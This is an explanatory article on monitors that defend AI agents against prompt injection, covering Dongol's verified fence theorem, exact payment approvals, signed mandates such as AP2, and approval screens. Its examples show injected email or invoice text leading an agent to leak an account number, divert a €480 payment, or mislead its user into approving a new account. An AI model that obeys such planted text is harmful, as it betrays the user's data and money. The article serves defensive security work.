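Tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. In November 2026, Dongol proved results about monitors for a mathematical model of an agent. In this model, the attacker can choose which text the language model obeys and when. The proof assistant Isabelle checked about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs, including verdicts on 25 example agents.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent holds her private account number and has a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains a hidden instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the URL. If the agent obeys, the attacker finds the number in the site's log. A monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still write the request, but the monitor denies it.

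Dongol's fence theorem extends this to every plan the agent might have. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives them back, then injections add no leak to those the task already has. Some of the assumptions are demanding:

- Every tool call and every read of outside text passes through the monitor.
- Each injection produces a single tool call.
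- The model does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker cannot see that the monitor has denied a request.

An agent with an ordinary browser outside the monitor's control violates the first. An error message that reaches the attacker violates the last.

The monitor should withdraw the sending tool before the agent reads the email. If the agent reads the email, looks up a secret, and only then loses the tool, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the email and the lookup is still too late, because the agent may have other private data in memory from an earlier session. If the agent needs the tool again, the monitor should return it only in a fresh session, without the email in the model's context.

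The theorem covers leaks of private data, so a diverted payment that reveals nothing is outside its scope. A monitor that has withdrawn the payment tool will stop that payment too, but it will also stop the genuine one. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies everything would meet the definition of security, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Approving a tool or approving a payment

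An agent that must read first and pay afterwards needs a way to regain access to the payment tool. The usual way is to ask the user, and exactly what the user approves matters a great deal.

Suppose the monitor displays the prompt "Allow the agent to make one payment?" and the user agrees. Before the agent pays Norwood Print as planned, the model follows a hidden order and requests a payment of €480 to account 9902. The monitor allows it because the user approved one payment. This uses up the approval, so the monitor denies the payment to Norwood Print.

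Now suppose the monitor asks, "Pay €480 to account 4471?" The same injected request no longer matches.

| | User approves one use of the payment tool | User approves €480 to account 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected request for €480 to account 9902 | Allowed | Denied |
| Planned payment of €480 to account 4471 | Denied, because the approval is spent | Allowed |

An injection could still request a payment of exactly €480 to account 4471. The monitor would allow that payment and then deny the planned one as a duplicate, so Norwood Print would receive the right amount once, slightly early.

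The table takes an example that Dongol analysed for messages and applies it to payments. In that example, approving the sending tool leaks private data, while approving the exact message does not, as long as the attacker sees only the content and order of messages. An attacker who can also time them may learn a little. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the agent to pay account 4471 an amount equal to the user's rent. If the rent is €480, the request matches the approval and the money leaves early; otherwise it leaves on schedule. An attacker who can measure the difference learns whether the rent is €480.

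### Signing the payment itself

Exact approval works only if the monitor can tell that the approval came from the user. A digital signature can prove this if the user's phone shows the payee and the amount, waits for the user to confirm them, and then signs them with the usual protection against replay.

This signature covers the action itself rather than an instruction such as "pay today's invoice", so a misled model can request a different payment but cannot complete it.

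Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies. It applies this idea to shopping, using signed records called mandates. When the user is present, they sign a mandate for a particular basket of goods at a particular price. For a purchase the agent will make later on its own, the user signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price.

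Signing a mandate for a particular basket is like approving an exact call. Signing an advance mandate is closer to approving a tool with limits, because the agent still chooses the purchase. A misled agent could spend the full amount on something that meets the conditions but that the user would not have chosen. Narrower conditions limit what a misled agent can do, but they require the user to decide more beforehand.

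### What the user sees before approving

Every system that asks for approval depends on someone reading the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. CaMeL's developers share this concern, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. People who are asked about every payment learn to press "yes". Progent's 6 per cent is encouraging, but it comes from a benchmark and does not measure how carefully people would read the questions.

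The attacker can also deceive the user through the agent's text. CaMeL and Progent are not designed to stop an injection that changes only what the model writes. Hidden text in the invoice could make the model write to the user, "Norwood Print has changed banks, so please approve the new account." No tool has run at that point, so the monitor has nothing to block. The user then approves a €480 payment to account 9902, and the signature on it is genuine.

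A better approval screen would leave out the model's explanation. The payment software could take the account number directly from the request, compare it with the account it paid last time, and warn the user that Norwood Print's account number has changed. The user could then call the company on a phone number from an old invoice.
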